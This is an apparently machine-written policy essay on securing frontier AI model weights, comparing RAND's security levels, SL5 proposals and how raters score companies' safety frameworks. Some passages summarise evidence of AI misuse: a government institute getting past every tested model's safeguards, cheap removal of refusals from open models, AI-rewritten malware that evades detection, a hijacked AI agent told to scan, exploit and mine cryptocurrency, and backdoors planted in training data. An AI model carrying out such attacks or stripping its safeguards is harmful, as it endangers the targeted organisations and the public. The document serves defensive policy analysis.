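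*Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that, by 2026, capabilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months. At that rate, the length of task grows at least eightfold in a year, compared with about 2.8 times at the older rate. The essay cites the institute's tests of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as further evidence of rapid progress in autonomous hacking. It suggests that such systems may now rival some of the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

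Completing a single task is much easier than attacking a well-defended company, where the attacker must string many steps together without being noticed. The institute tried to test this with a cyber range, a network of computers set up to resemble a real target. In the 2025 results, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the second or third. Those results are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, a real company, and Astra has turned unknown flaws in hardened software into working attacks. Ladish had described zero-days as a multimillion-dollar expense that even states ration. A gang that could get them from a model would no longer need a state's budget for that part of the work.

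The gang would first need such a model. Developers restrict what their models will do for strangers, and some of these restrictions have improved. The institute needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. But it found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection in fields other than biology was often weaker. Attackers can also wait for a freely downloadable model. The institute cites outside estimates that these trail the best closed models by four to eight months, and anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse. The delay does give defenders time to fix flaws.

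Real attacks provide similar evidence. In the September 2026 report that contained its distillation figures, Anthropic said AI had directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations it described, often with people overseeing them. One group, whose methods resembled those of the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, used AI at nearly every stage of its attacks on Ukrainian officials. It built a system that detected when security software had flagged its malware and rewrote the code until it passed. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, gives the strongest version of the company's claim about small attackers. However, Anthropic's cases include only the misuse of its own models that it detects, so they can't show how common such attackers are.

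Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a cruder example, which researchers at the security company Symantec caught using a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Attackers sent the decoy their complete instructions, telling the hijacked model to scan the internet for targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The researchers found nothing new in the individual techniques, but thought that combining them in one self-directed agent lowered the skill needed for a broad campaign.

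That agent was looking for systems that had been left unsecured, and a developer with competent basic security should have few of them. The case is evidence that a beginner can now work more like a lone professional, a move from OC1 towards OC2. Astra's discoveries are relevant to the higher tiers, but OpenAI made them in its own tests. Neither case establishes that a ten-person gang can carry out a complete OC4 operation.

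Much of the difference between states and gangs also lies outside hacking skill. RAND's OC4 attackers have legal cover, intercepted communications and people trained in physical operations, and OC5 attackers have access that their states built up over decades. A model can write a persuasive message to an employee, but it can't provide immunity from arrest or an agent who has spent five years inside a chip supplier. AI therefore reduces the differences between tiers most in attacks carried out through software. AI also helps defenders. OpenAI said it used its own models to identify the engineer who had planted the recorder, although someone had to find the device first.

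A new panel of experts could test how far the tiers have shifted by using RAND's method to rescore the attack vectors for a ten-person gang with 2026 AI models. If the gang scored above the minimum on any of the eight vectors that the first panel considered a concern only with states, the list of measures for SL3 would have a gap, and developers estimated to be at SL3 would be less secure against criminals than that level implies. RAND's 2026 study of research secrets left the five tiers unchanged.

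## How much protection do analysts say is needed, and by when?

Recent estimates suggest that frontier developers are at about SL3. Whether that is enough depends on what their models can do. Analysts who name a required level tend to choose SL3 for models that could help terrorists and SL5 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. They disagree about whether anyone can reach SL5 and whether one company should adopt it before its rivals do.

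### SL3 for the models of 2025

Stein-Perlman judged in 2025 that the models of the time needed SL3. He worried that criminals would steal the weights and then publish them or let them spread, giving extremists a copy without filters. He thought real assurance would take SL5, but argued that even a company focused on safety should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful companies would be putting it under pressure to move quickly. His choice of SL3 therefore reflects what one company can reasonably do while its rivals do less, and a government able to bind every company might ask for more.

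RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 was only an outline of about forty measures on top of those for SL1 and SL2. Some were too vague for an auditor to check, such as "general increased capacity" for the security team. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, contains 262 controls, or individual security requirements. The researchers adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue maintained by NIST, the American standards agency. The draft SL5 standard uses the same catalogue, so a company that adopts the SL3 controls could later add those for SL5 without changing systems.

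The 262 controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. The 2024 list had 38 vectors, eight of which only states could use. That left at most 30 for criminals and insiders, so 31 is about the number one would expect if the new standard mostly leaves out such state-only methods.

RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months. A developer that began on the day of publication would finish between late February and late August 2027. This period is a design goal, and a large company may need longer because, as Nevo points out, the software at leading developers can run to billions of lines. But if RAND is roughly right, a company that has promised to stop criminals can't use lack of time as an excuse for long.

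### SL5 once AI speeds up AI research

Stein-Perlman wants SL5 by the time a company has what he calls "10x AIs", systems as useful to it as making all its employees work ten times faster. He estimates that they would only triple the pace of AI progress, because progress depends more on computing power than on labour. A thief with enough processors could use the stolen model to speed up its own research in the same way. Stein-Perlman considers SL3 and SL4 far too weak for such a model because, he argues, theft would leave the developer no time for safety.

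Similarly, a primary use for Thiergart and colleagues' standard is at a developer close to fully automating its AI research. They expect the developer's model to become more valuable for research inside the company and less for serving customers. States would then have strong reasons to steal the model, or to sabotage it so that a rival country doesn't benefit. The company would also lose less by strictly isolating the model from the internet, because customers would be using it less.

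The two triggers may be some time apart, because AI could greatly speed up a company's researchers well before it could replace them. A company that waited until full automation was close might already have passed Stein-Perlman's threshold.

An advocate of SL5 argued in an online discussion that a company with 10x AIs would soon need the same protection for its research secrets as for its weights. It would also have to prevent unauthorised use of the model on its own machines, for example by foreign agents doing weapons research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some measures needed to keep research secrets from highly capable states might take years to prepare. A company that started protecting its secrets only after securing its weights would probably be late.

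### What SL5 would take

In 2024, RAND did not think a company could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using off-the-shelf products and standard practice. Developers would first have to create several of the SL5 measures, such as a hardware device for running models, similar to the tamper-resistant modules that store encryption keys. RAND had avoided measures that needed novel research or might prove infeasible, but it still wrote that some of the work "may require years to implement" and that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to complete it. It advised companies that needed to move up several security levels within a few years to start the slowest measures early, alongside the basic ones.

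Thiergart and colleagues take a similar approach in their March 2026 draft, which concentrates on what a company must plan years ahead, such as secure buildings, special chips and vetted staff. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, but they aren't asking developers to operate at that level now. Several analysts call this "optionality".

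Their design puts research on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, the most sensitive models sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and cryptographically signed code can run. A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails. For example, stealing two terabytes of weights at 100 kilobytes a second would take about 230 days, and the thief would have to use the whole connection undetected throughout.

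The limit would also hinder developers that want to train a model across several sites, which involves sending large updates between them. Under the draft, anything above the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make such training infeasible. They speculate about a form of training in which the sites exchange their updates once a day on physical media.

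Chips and people are harder to obtain on short notice. The draft calls for AI processors that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host computer or physically possesses the hardware. Existing commercial processors don't meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attack. Chip makers take years to develop new features, so an AI developer has to ask for them while the maker is still planning the chip.

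The draft sets five levels of vetting and monitoring for staff, and nobody may be alone in the most secure areas. It leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough to protect against a top-priority operation without the government's help. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said the industry could not simply copy government practice because security clearances take too long, many technical staff are not American citizens, strict compartments would slow research too much, and few engineers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert.

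RAND's 2024 levels concern the theft of weights, whereas the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues also covers sabotage, including hidden attacks in training data. The draft requires developers to isolate outside data and check it before use, but nobody can yet reliably detect such attacks when a skilled state is behind them. Thiergart and colleagues say this part of the standard needs research breakthroughs that may not come. An SL5 system that resists theft may therefore be possible well before one that resists every kind of attack in the draft.

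RAND has since become more optimistic about securing data centres that run finished models without training new ones. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which it published on 4 August 2026, proposes SL5 facilities for this use. The design separates the system into strictly divided parts and uses data diodes, devices that physically allow information to flow in only one direction. It also relies on formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a component behaves as intended. RAND claims that such centres "can be built today with proven technologies".

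This partly answers the question Thiergart raised in 2025, whether a company could keep running models for users at SL5 at all. It also qualifies RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible, which Anthropic relied on when it dropped its ASL-4 requirement. But RAND recommends the centres for national security and emergency response. A consumer chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is a very different system, and a company automating its research also needs to train models.

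### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo doesn't expect companies to reach SL5 without help, for two reasons. A company bears only part of the harm when someone compromises its system. For example, if a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the company would not lose profits in peacetime. A company that spent heavily on security while its competitors didn't would also fall behind them.

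He therefore proposes a two-to-three-year national programme led from the White House. Government research agencies would develop tools for hardening software and testing hardware, and the government would share some of its technology for detecting tampering. Security agencies would help companies screen staff, which has a precedent in the nuclear industry. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using zero-days, physical intrusion and employees' credentials, and the companies would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly.

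The most expensive part is a secure data centre. Nevo suggests starting with a feasibility study, then building small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, and finally full-scale facilities, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the facilities, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as they do the Department of Energy's national laboratories. In an emergency, the pilot sites could also house a model whose developer discovered only after training how dangerous it was. That would help a company that had crossed a threshold before it was ready, though it couldn't use the model there to train a successor.

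Nevo was the first author of RAND's 2024 report, so his proposal isn't independent support for RAND's levels. He is also a senior author of *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which ranks security projects based on the views of more than 20 experts and includes public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and two of them own part of it. RAND disclosed this and had independent reviewers check for bias. The people who agree that SL5 needs government help are a small circle who know one another's work, though several have long experience of defending against states.

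The estimates of how long SL5 would take are rough:

| Source and date | Time given | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, February 2024 | Perhaps five years of research and development | Early 2029 |
| RAND, 2024 | Years for some measures | None |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | The option within three years; she thought the work needed to happen in one to two | Mid-2026 to mid-2028 |
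| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | The option by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to switch it on | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 |
| Nevo | A sprint of two to three years | Depends on when it starts |

Stein-Perlman, drawing on conversations with security specialists, thinks reaching the needed level of protection in less than a couple of years would be prohibitively expensive. He adds that AI may soon speed up some security work, so companies should begin with the parts it won't help much with. These probably include construction and chip design.

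These dates are uncomfortably late if the companies' own forecasts are right. Thiergart and colleagues quote OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and Dario Amodei's remark that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. Counting from the date of their draft, that would be between March 2027 and March 2028. If a company gained the SL5 option at the end of 2028 and activated it immediately, it would finish by mid-2029, about fifteen months after March 2028. The forecasts may prove too early, but a company can't consistently use them to attract investors while assuming it has until 2030 to prepare.

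### Could any defence hold for two years?

RAND's definition of SL5 gives neither a success rate nor a period, so people who argue about whether it is attainable may mean different things by it. The advocate of SL5 in the online discussion mentioned above wanted a top-priority Chinese operation to have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. That corresponds to a yearly risk of theft of about 5 to 11 per cent. Three independent operations, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, would raise the two-year risk to about 49 per cent.

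A critic who had worked in formal security replied that the only way to meet even the two-year target was never to create the model. He didn't think anyone could protect a file in constant use for that long, and he said RAND had left out many standard spying techniques. He didn't list them, so that claim is hard to judge. But RAND assumes that states have methods its experts don't know about and warns that its assessment may understate the threat.

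The critic also argued that, in his experience, client organisations that asked for a very high level of assurance rejected the measures it required, adopted weaker ones and then treated them as equivalent. He thought RAND's benchmark already showed signs of this because it calls for "strict limitation of external connections" to a network that it also describes as completely isolated. The SL5 draft adds some support for his argument. It keeps the isolated network but applies only a subset of the US government's rules for secure buildings, and it describes its vetting as a private approximation of government clearances. However, Thiergart and colleagues say openly where private measures may fall short, so they do not seem to be treating those measures as equivalent.

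The limit on outgoing data is probably the best reply to the critic, because it doesn't depend on keeping intruders out. At 30 kilobytes a second, moving two terabytes over the network would take more than two years. But a thief could shrink the file by storing the numbers less precisely, and an agent inside could try to steal the physical media that carry large transfers between sites. The limit slows theft and makes the thief rely more on people, but it can't guarantee a two-year delay.

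Security that eventually fails may still be worth having. Thiergart thinks that developers can at least make attacks much more expensive. If a state can run only a handful of top-priority operations, the extra expense may lead it to choose another target, and a theft that takes eighteen months gives it an older model than one that takes a week. Deterrence could also help. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage as the most important of all the projects, above any technical defence. Irregular's commercial interests are less of a concern here, because the company does not sell deterrence policy.

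The critic preferred to plan for what happens after a theft. He admitted that companies would be reluctant to do this, because they would have to accept that their defences were likely to fail.

### Systems trusted with classified data

Some people think SL5 must be attainable because governments already protect secrets from other states. The American government has used Claude to process classified information, so copies of Claude's weights are presumably on servers it trusts with that information. They argue that servers secure enough for secrets are also secure enough for weights.

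Others answer that foreign states have broken into government systems before. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. It cites press reports of NSA leaks and of WikiLeaks' claim to have obtained a trove of CIA hacking tools. These cases show that approval for classified data doesn't make a system immune, but such protection could still be useful, because we don't know how many attempts failed. RAND's SL5 benchmark treats protection at the level of top-secret intelligence as one requirement among many, which seems about right.

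A second answer, which doesn't depend on past breaches, is that Anthropic also keeps weights in data centres that serve ordinary customers and have to connect to the internet. A thief would target those copies, however secure the government's servers are, and Anthropic could remove those copies only by closing most of its business.

This answer works less well for a research model that the company never sells. The company could keep every copy of that model on protected servers, but it doesn't have enough of them to continue its research. One participant in the debate thought that moving to such servers before building enough of them would stop a company's frontier training for months, if not years. That risk is a good reason to start building early, though it doesn't show that SL5 is impossible.

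### Going first

Stein-Perlman thinks SL5 will become necessary, but he also thinks a company that adopted it alone would develop models more slowly and fall behind rivals that might be less careful. The only commercial benefit he mentions is that the company might become the American government's preferred supplier.

How much ground a leading developer would lose by adopting SL5 depends on how far SL5 slows it down, which nobody has measured. If the developer is six months ahead and SL5 cuts its speed by 30 per cent, a rival moving at full speed gains 0.3 months of progress each month and catches up after 20 months (6 ÷ 0.3). If a state steals the leader's weights, the state's own developers catch up at once. On these invented figures, a leader that expected a theft within a year would do better to accept the delay. But if SL5 halved the leader's speed, its lead would last only a year.

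The calculation leaves out that a state that can't steal from the leading developer can steal from the second-best one, which may have much weaker security. SL5 at the leader alone then denies the thief only the difference between the two companies' models. That difference may be large if only the leader has automated its research, but it is very small if the companies are weeks apart.

Optionality is meant to avoid the dilemma. Nevo argues that having the tools for SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI development, because companies needn't use them until they have to. This is a strong argument for paying for them now, especially if the government shares the cost. But optionality postpones the problem of going first until SL5 is activated, when the models will be most valuable and the pressure to keep racing greatest. A company would also have trouble proving to its rivals that it had activated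 SL5. Thiergart suggests that governments could reward higher security with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules, which would offset some of the cost without requiring rivals to trust one another.

### What secrecy buys when open models follow closely

Freely downloadable models are estimated to trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, so preventing a theft may gain a developer only that much time.

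This objection is stronger against the case for SL3. If another company publishes a comparable model without effective safeguards, extremists no longer need to steal one. A delay of some months still helps if health agencies use it to prepare, but a developer's security can't provide lasting protection once others make the same capability freely available.

The objection is weaker for models that speed up AI research. Outsiders estimate the lag by comparing models they can test, and a developer's best internal model may be well ahead of those. The lag would also grow if that model tripled the developer's pace while its followers continued as before. After one year, a follower that started four months behind would be about two years and four months behind, measured in progress at the old rate.

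Thiergart has another reply, which holds even if China has caught up. When two countries are level and both are close to automating AI research, each has more reason to sabotage the other. A developer that lost weeks or months to sabotage at that point might never recover its position. This argument is about protecting the integrity of the models and the computers they run on, not about secrecy. It supports strong security, but it assumes that a short interruption could decide the race, and Thiergart says nobody knows how long the interruption would have to last.

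### One developer judged by each standard

Suppose Calder, the fictional developer, has found the forgotten copy of its weights and spent a year improving its defences. It now actually meets SL3, so a criminal gang or a dishonest employee would probably fail to steal its model. It has not ordered special chips or planned secure buildings. The table shows whether this protection would be enough for each of two models it might own.

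| Standard | A model that could help extremists make a biological weapon | A model that makes its researchers ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Stein-Perlman's | Adequate for a company acting alone | Two levels short |
| RAND's SL3 controls | Passes if all 262 controls are in place | The same, since the controls don't change with the model |
| The draft by Thiergart and colleagues | No shortfall unless Calder has decided that the model needs SL5, but no preparation either | Far short if Calder has decided that it needs SL5, and unable to switch it on within six months |
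| Nevo's | Calder has done its share, but the country still lacks the means to reach SL5 | The country has no secure facility to which Calder could move the model |
| The critic's, that no defence can stop a top-priority operation | Useful against criminals | No developer could pass, so Calder should plan for a theft |

Calder could also meet SL3 and still fail some of RAND's 262 controls if it stopped thieves by a method that isn't on the list. An auditor checking those controls would then mark it down, even if a skilled team had tried and failed to steal the weights.

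In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, each company sets the capability threshold at which a model needs SL5. Calder could therefore avoid a bad verdict on the second model by setting its threshold high. An assessor using the draft to judge Calder would need an outside threshold, such as Stein-Perlman's.

The verdict also depends on timing. Another year of hard work would do little to protect Calder's second model, because the chips and buildings needed for SL5 take more than a year to build. If an assessor waited until the model was finished to call Calder's security inadequate, they would be right, but several years too late for Calder to do much about it.

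## Can security be judged from public documents?

An assessor who wants to warn a developer in time has little evidence except what the developer has published. Public documents are good evidence of which attackers a company has promised to stop, but much weaker evidence of whether it could stop them. The ratings of 2025 and 2026 rely mainly on such documents, and both the raters and the companies have pointed out problems with this approach.

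### Silence and secrecy

Wang and colleagues gave eleven of sixteen companies zero for weight security because they found no adequate public evidence of it. They concede that a company might deserve a higher score. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep its promise to protect its weights and still score zero. Fully disclosing how a company guards its weights could also make them less secure, and some companies may lack the authority to publish what they have shared with governments or other firms.

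An assessor can infer little from a company's silence about a security measure if companies that have the measure rarely mention it. Suppose half of all developers run an insider threat programme for their models. If 60 per cent of those mention it publicly, a silent company still has a 29 per cent chance of running one (0.2 ÷ 0.7). If only 10 per cent mention it, the chance is 47 per cent (0.45 ÷ 0.95), and the assessor has learned almost nothing from the silence. The lower rate is probably more realistic. Anthropic was the only company to get the mark for such a programme, and it is hard to believe that Apple, Google and Microsoft, which have had trade secrets to protect for decades, make no effort to catch employees who steal their models.

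Wang and colleagues reply that companies could probably publish some more information without harming their finances, reputation or security. They call this a "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. Their evidence is that at least one company had passed each of the three indicators for weight security, so others could presumably publish the same kind of information. This is suggestive, but publishing may harm a company in ways that nobody notices.

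A more direct test is to ask what a thief would gain from each fact.

| Fact | Value to the public | Value to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Which attackers the company plans for | High: it shows the scope of the promise | Low, though an admitted gap may attract attention |
| Whether outsiders audited or tested the defences, who they were and when | High | Almost none |
| Roughly how many people can reach the weights | High: it shows the size of the insider risk | Low without names |
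| General types of control, such as approval by a second person | Moderate | Low to moderate: a skilled thief would expect them |
| Names and roles of the people with access | Low | High: a list of people to bribe or trick |
| Location of copies, network layout, settings that trigger an alarm | Low | High |
| Weaknesses that testers found and nobody has fixed | High | High |

The first four rows contain most of what an outsider needs to judge a commitment, and companies have already published some of it. METR found measures for securing model weights in eleven companies' policies. Anthropic listed the attackers that its ASL-3 standard covers and most of those it doesn't. A rough count of the excluded insiders would have helped in the dispute between Oliver Habryka and Holden Karnofsky. Habryka had assumed that Anthropic's exclusion of insiders covered at most 100 people, and he thought Karnofsky's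 reading of it covered up to 3,000.

Unfixed weaknesses are particularly hard to disclose because the information is useful to thieves as well as the public. A company can avoid this problem by fixing the weaknesses first and then reporting how many there were and how serious they were.

The claim that disclosure has no downside is weaker for reputation. Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that it had SL2 in place, and Stein-Perlman judged that level inadequate. OpenAI named no attackers, so nobody could identify any it had failed to plan for. Companies will see little benefit in disclosing a modest level of security unless raters score them higher for it than for disclosing nothing.

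Wang and colleagues' three indicators require only the kinds of fact in the upper rows. A zero is therefore a fair score for disclosure, even if it is a poor guide to how hard the weights would be to steal. As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they have done to keep it.

### Promises and practice

A company's policy can also mislead when it is long and detailed. Stelling and colleagues, who score safety frameworks, expect that they may underrate a company with strong defences and sparse documents, or overrate one that makes detailed commitments and ignores them. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A draft of that framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's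 thresholds for cyberattack in July 2025, and xAI left them out of the final version it published in August.

Neither lapse concerns the security of model weights, but both are reasons to doubt that a company will do what it has written. The International AI Safety Report's experts took a similar view of the frameworks in general, writing that implementation "can be mixed", according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025).

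Companies can also rewrite a promise. Anthropic narrowed its commitments to tackle insider threats by excluding employees who could get access to the weights, but kept its promise about other employees. TIME overstated the change when it reported in July 2025 that the company had removed these commitments days before it released its Claude 4 models. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score partly because of the change. "That's very bad process," said Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder. Anthropic could have rewritten the promise without changing its defences, so the lower score reflects a weaker promise and doesn't show whether the defences got weaker.

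Stelling and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that their criteria cover practices a company ought to document publicly. They say a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is a good reason to score frameworks for holding companies to account, but it doesn't help much in predicting which company will be robbed.

Penalties may lead companies to follow their written commitments more closely, but they also give companies a reason to commit to less in writing. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to stop criminal gangs than a promise to provide "appropriate" security. The fine is small for a company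 with billions in revenue, so its effect on what companies write may be slight, but a law that penalizes broken commitments works best if it also requires those commitments to be specific.

Specific promises are useful to outsiders even when nobody can inspect the servers. Habryka could only argue that Anthropic was breaking its policy because Anthropic had said which attackers it would stop. Nobody could make a similar argument about OpenAI's six headings.

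### Companies with little to guard

Mistral, which got an F in the *AI Safety Index* for Summer 2026, told the news site Axios that the index unfairly penalises open-source efforts, in which companies publish their models' weights (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral said that businesses using its models decide how to adapt them and can add whatever safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine the models independently.

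The objection is correct for weights that a company has already published, since anyone can download them. But the company has to protect weights until it decides to publish them. If they are stolen before then, it loses the choice of whether to release them, possibly before it has tested whether the model is dangerous. The leaks that RAND discussed in 2024 involved Meta and Mistral, both of which publish many of their models.

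The objection doesn't explain much of Mistral's grade either. Protection against theft made up only about 1.4 per cent of the overall grade if graders weighted everything equally. The Future of Life Institute's first request to Mistral was to publish a full safety framework. Mistral had promised one at the Seoul summit but, according to Stelling and colleagues, was among six signatories that had not delivered.

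The raters treat such companies inconsistently. SaferAI scores only companies that have published a framework, so Mistral does not appear in its ranking. The Future of Life Institute includes companies without one and gives them low grades. Wang and colleagues passed companies by default on labelling AI-generated images and audio if their flagship models produced neither, but in their summary tables they failed companies on weight security even when these had no frontier weights to protect. The default passes raised the average score for labelling from 84 per cent, among the eight companies that made image or audio models, to 92 per cent for all sixteen.

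Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments apply only to the companies they suit. Raters could likewise mark an indicator "not applicable" to companies it doesn't suit and leave it out of their averages. For a company that publishes its weights, a more useful indicator would be whether it has a rule for when a model is too dangerous to publish. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggested that developers adopt rules of this kind.

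### How scoring choices affect the rankings

The table compares the ratings of seven American and British developers. It includes SaferAI's risk treatment score because that score covers security as well as filters and monitoring. The Future of Life Institute's scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Wang and colleagues, all commitments | Wang and colleagues, weight security | SaferAI 2025, overall | SaferAI 2025, risk treatment | Future of Life Institute, Summer 2025 | Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 |
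|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% | 34% | 41% | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% | 33% | 38% | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 33% | 20% | 27% | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 0% | 21% | 20% | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Not rated | Not rated | 16% | 5% | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% | 18% | 28% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 18% | 23% | Not rated | Not rated |

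Anthropic and OpenAI come first and second, or tie for first, in every column. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the raters read many of the same documents and the Future of Life Institute borrows SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six domains. The order of the other companies depends on what each rater counts. Microsoft ties for first on weight security and comes third on risk treatment, but the Future of Life Institute doesn't rate it. xAI, which made the boldest claim about keeping out non-state thieves, has the lowest risk treatment score of the twelve companies SaferAI assessed.

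The assessments disagree most clearly over Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI's 2025 round put Meta slightly ahead, while AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. In SaferAI's first round, in October 2024, Meta scored 14 per cent and DeepMind about twice that, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI changed its method between the rounds, although Semafor describes them as the same analysis. In 2024 SaferAI read every public document, including research papers and model cards, but in 2025 it read only the frameworks. It made the change partly because companies differ so much in how many papers they publish.

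That change probably hurt DeepMind, which, according to Campos, had done some good safety research but made few solid commitments. Meta had meanwhile published its first framework, with concrete threat scenarios and detailed plans for monitoring a model after release. DeepMind's framework contains more phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", and SaferAI gives such wording lower marks than firm commitments.

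DeepMind replied to TIME that the 2025 reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts" and that its approach to safety and security extended well beyond what they covered. SaferAI's rating does leave out some of those efforts, by design. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint about firm commitments, or Campos's other criticism, that Google had released Gemini 2.5 without sharing safety information.

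Meta's lead also disappears when the comparison is limited to risk treatment, which is closer to security. DeepMind scored 27 per cent there and Meta 20. Meta is ahead overall because it did better in SaferAI's other three groups of criteria, and SaferAI weights all four equally. Doubling the weight of risk treatment would put DeepMind ahead by about 21.6 to 21.0. SaferAI's ranking therefore doesn't show that Meta has promised better protection against theft. DeepMind recommended RAND security levels for its most dangerous models, whereas the passages of Meta's policy that METR quotes name no attackers.

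Small gaps in SaferAI's scores also depend on a few close judgements. Its researchers mark each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent, and admit that the line between "partially addressed" (25) and "moderately addressed" (50) is not always sharp. There are 65 criteria, so raising one of average weight from 25 to 50 adds about 0.4 points to the total. Three such changes would erase Meta's one-point lead over DeepMind, or Anthropic's over OpenAI.

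Yes-or-no marks still require judgement. About 53 per cent of Wang and colleagues' final marks were passes, and two people giving passes at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The two markers initially agreed on 76 per cent of marks, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The final marks should be more reliable, because the whole team discussed every disagreement. But weight security has only three marks, so changing one moves a company's score for weight security by 33 percentage points.

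The Future of Life Institute averages its panel's grades and keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every expert gave a C or that some gave a B and others a D.

The five companies that answered the institute's 2026 survey all ranked above the four that didn't. xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of the difference between the two groups may come from disclosure alone, because respondents could supply evidence that graders would otherwise lack. But companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to fill in a survey, and the institute criticised gaps in xAI's testing as well.

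### What a sound grade requires

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung wrote their rubric when only four companies had published frameworks. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators to help graders apply them. Together, the criteria cover whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can check. The rubric isn't specific to security, but it works well for assessing a promise to protect model weights.

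| Criterion | What a grader would ask about weight security | What public documents can show |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the measures stop the attackers the company has in mind? | The reasoning, but seldom the test results |
| Robustness | If one defence fails, will another hold? | The general design |
| Feasibility | Does the company have the staff, money and technology? | Little |
| Compliance | Who is responsible, and who checks that they do it? | Assigned roles, but not behaviour |
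| Empowerment | Can security staff resist pressure from the product team? | Little |
| Transparency | Would two readers agree on what the company has promised? | Nearly everything a grader needs |
| External scrutiny | Do outside experts review the plan and check that the company carries it out? | Whether the company has promised this, and sometimes whether it has happened |

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung think access to confidential information helps most with assessing credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. Those four criteria cover most of what determines whether a thief would succeed. Public documents are better evidence on the other three criteria than on these four, and a grader who has only public documents should say so beside the grade.

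The feasibility criterion would also change some commitments' scores. SaferAI rewards firm commitments, and Anthropic's 2025 commitment to resist "state-level adversaries" was firmer than anything its main competitors had written. Anthropic later said that the measures it had in mind might be impossible for a company acting alone. A grader who asked whether the technology existed would have given the commitment a lower score before Anthropic withdrew it.

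The three researchers advise against giving a framework a single overall grade. They imagine one with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for the other five criteria. It would average about 2.9 on the American four-point scale, between a B- and a B, because it would be clear, well staffed and open to scrutiny, but it wouldn't keep anyone safe. The researchers suggest that graders who must combine the marks could multiply the scores for the three broader categories, so that a zero for effectiveness makes the total zero. The same reasoning applies to a company that has excellent misuse filters but leaves a copy of its weights unguarded.

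Wang and colleagues, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute still publish overall scores, along with the component scores. The rubric paper favors surveying more than 20 experts, if that many are available, and suggests reporting how much they disagree. The Future of Life Institute used seven experts.

The rubric contains no sample commitments, so a company with a low grade would know what to improve but not how. Its criteria are hard to measure objectively, few experts can apply them, and graders may struggle to tell the middle grades apart. Stelling and colleagues point out that the paper proposing the rubric did not apply it to any framework.

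### Who the assessors are

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation. Axios notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share significant concerns about advanced AI. One grader, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which advocates regulation. The institute says it chose the panel for expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, so it evidently didn't consider advocacy a conflict.

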